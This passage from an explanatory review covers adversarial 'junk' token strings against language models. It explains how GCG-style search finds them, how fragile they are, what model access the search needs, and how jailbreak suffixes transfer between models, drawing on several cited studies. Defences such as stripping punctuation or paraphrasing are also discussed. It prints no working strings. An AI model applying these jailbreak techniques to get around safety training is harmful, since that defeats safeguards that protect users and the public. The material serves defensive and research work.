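In another comparison, Cherepanova and Zou took the vector that the last layer produces at each prompt's final token, reduced these vectors to two dimensions and plotted them. On Llama 2, junk prompts formed a cluster separate from both random and readable prompts, while on Vicuna they lay between the two. Prompts from AutoPrompt fell into the same cluster as those from GCG, so the pattern is not specific to one search program.

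However, some separation from random strings was inevitable. The final vector largely determines how the reply begins, and the plot for Llama 2 7B included only junk prompts that had worked. Those prompts make the model start its reply with the first word of a chosen sentence, whereas, according to Cherepanova and Zou, chat models typically answer a random string by saying that it makes no sense.

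### How models use unreadable text

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether unreadable text can carry information. They took a readable passage and used a program similar to GCG to search for a garbled version from which two models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, could reconstruct the original. They then gave the garbled passage to other models and asked questions about it in plain English.

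One set of passages described things that don't exist, so the models could not answer from memory, and the other was 100 easy arithmetic problems. As a baseline, Duan and colleagues shuffled the words of each passage and inserted special characters. The table shows the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4o, that were not used in the search.

| Passage | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
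| Readable | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with symbols | 54% | 27% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |

The garbled passages worked much better than the shuffled ones, although both look like noise to a person. Base models could use the garbled passages too. With eight readable examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B solved 42 per cent of the garbled arithmetic problems and 87 per cent of the readable ones.

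Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time and measured how far each removal moved the model's final vector. Words from the original passage usually had the largest effect. The model's internal vectors also partly restored the original word order, and they moved closer to those for the readable passage once the model reached the question. The models therefore seem to pick out keywords, ignore much of the rest and use the question to work out how the words fit together.

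These passages are quite different from junk strings, because the search started from the shuffled words of the original and many of those words survived. The results show that a text can look meaningless and still contain usable information, but not that a string without any relevant words would. The keywords in Rando and Vaiter's strings, though, suggest that those strings may work similarly.

Garbled text can also serve as training material. Duan and colleagues trained three base models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, keeping the answers readable but varying the instructions. On a broad set of benchmarks, the models averaged 64 per cent after training on readable instructions and 63 per cent after training on garbled ones. They averaged 58 per cent after training with no instructions and 55 per cent with random tokens instead. The readable answers therefore accounted for most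 of the performance, but the garbled instructions also helped.

### How small changes break the strings

Most junk prompts stop working after a tiny change. When Cherepanova and Zou removed or replaced one random token in successful 20-token prompts, more than 70 per cent failed. (Their abstract gives a success rate below 20 per cent after removing one token, which implies that more than 80 per cent failed.) Changing two or more tokens broke over 90 per cent. Rearranging tokens did slightly less damage, but moving at least four broke more than 95 per cent.

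Removing all the punctuation reduced the success rate to 3 per cent or less. Punctuation was common in the prompts for Llama 2, so this often meant deleting several tokens at once. Cherepanova and Zou suggest removing punctuation as a simple defence, along with paraphrasing a message or splitting it into different tokens. But removing punctuation from every message would also ruin code and mathematics.

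A prompt counts as a failure in these rates whenever the reply no longer contains the exact target, even if the reply stays on the same subject. The rates apply only to 20-token prompts. Rando and Vaiter did not test how often a random change breaks one of their 100-token strings, which may be more robust because each token is a smaller part of the string.

A fragile string is harder to use because ordinary software may change a message before it reaches the model. A program might trim spaces, replace unusual characters or add a system prompt, and any of these changes could stop the string from working.

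A string's fragility doesn't make it harder to find. The search has to succeed only once, with the exact tokens it has chosen, and the loss guides it before it succeeds. If replacing a token in the string lowers the probability of one target token from 0.9 to 0.4, greedy decoding may choose a different token and make the string fail, but the loss rises by only 0.81. When a search reaches this failed string from a worse one, the lower loss still shows that it is close.

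A working string may have many neighbours that also work. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token string has about 640,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token. If four out of five of these fail, about 128,000 still work. A string can therefore be fragile for a user, who can't control which change occurs, even though a search could find many working strings nearby.

Fragility would make the search harder if the goal were a string that survives changes. The program would have to evaluate several altered copies of each candidate, so with ten copies, each step would take about ten times as many function evaluations. Suitable strings might also be much rarer.

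### Access and transfer

Finding a string requires more access to the model than sending one, because greedy random search relies on the probabilities of the target tokens. Some services reveal only the few most probable tokens at each step. If a replacement raised the probability of a target token from one in a billion to one in a million, the token would still be missing from the list, so the searcher would see no improvement. Rando and Vaiter leave open whether their search could be adapted to such limited information, or to a service that returns only the reply.

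A string may also fail when typed, because the search enters tokens directly and can split text in ways the tokeniser never would. Chat services also generally prevent users from entering reserved control tokens, such as those in the Mistral strings. Rando and Vaiter print their strings as text but do not report how many still work when typed. Duan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by converting every candidate to text and retokenising it for each model before computing the loss.

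Someone without access to a model's probabilities could search for a string on an open model and hope that it also works on the target model. The evidence on transfer comes mainly from suffix attacks. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, used GCG to find 20-token suffixes and tested them on 13 open models. Each suffix had to work for 25 harmful requests at once. They measured a suffix's effect as the share of harmful replies a model gave with the suffix minus the share it gave without it.

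Some suffixes transferred to models with lighter safety training, but transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chat model, had no measurable effect on Llama 2 7B or Gemma 7B, which had both gone through preference alignment. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the two sizes of Llama 2. Suffixes optimised directly on the larger Llama 2 raised its share of harmful replies by only about 4 percentage points.

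These low rates don't conflict with Rando and Vaiter's successes on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, because using 100 tokens to force one chosen opening is a different task from making a single suffix work for 25 requests. Meade and colleagues stress that transferable suffixes may exist even though GCG didn't reliably find them. They reproduced an earlier result in which suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They draw few conclusions from these two models because OpenAI may have patched them or added filters.

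Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) are more positive about transfer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, they say that nonsensical suffixes often work on requests and models they weren't optimised for, and they identify three statistical properties that correlate strongly with this success. One is a property of the readable request without any suffix. A junk string comes without a request, so it may transfer quite differently.

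No published study seems to have tested whether strings made entirely of junk transfer between models. Duan and colleagues' garbled passages worked on models from several companies, but they contained many of the original words, which every model has learned. A string that depends on the quirks of one model's weights would probably transfer less well. A second model with a different vocabulary would also split the string into different tokens, making transfer harder.

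Rando and Vaiter treat junking as a diagnostic rather than a realistic threat. They propose adding discovered strings to safety training and testing whether this makes models more robust. The training would help little if a new search found other strings, so the model would have to generalise from the examples. Duan and colleagues' work on garbled arithmetic problems gives some reason to think it could. Models trained on garbled problems averaged 32 per cent accuracy on new garbled problems, compared with 21 per cent for models trained on readable ones. The corresponding test for junking would be to run a fresh search on the retrained model and see whether the search needs more function evaluations.
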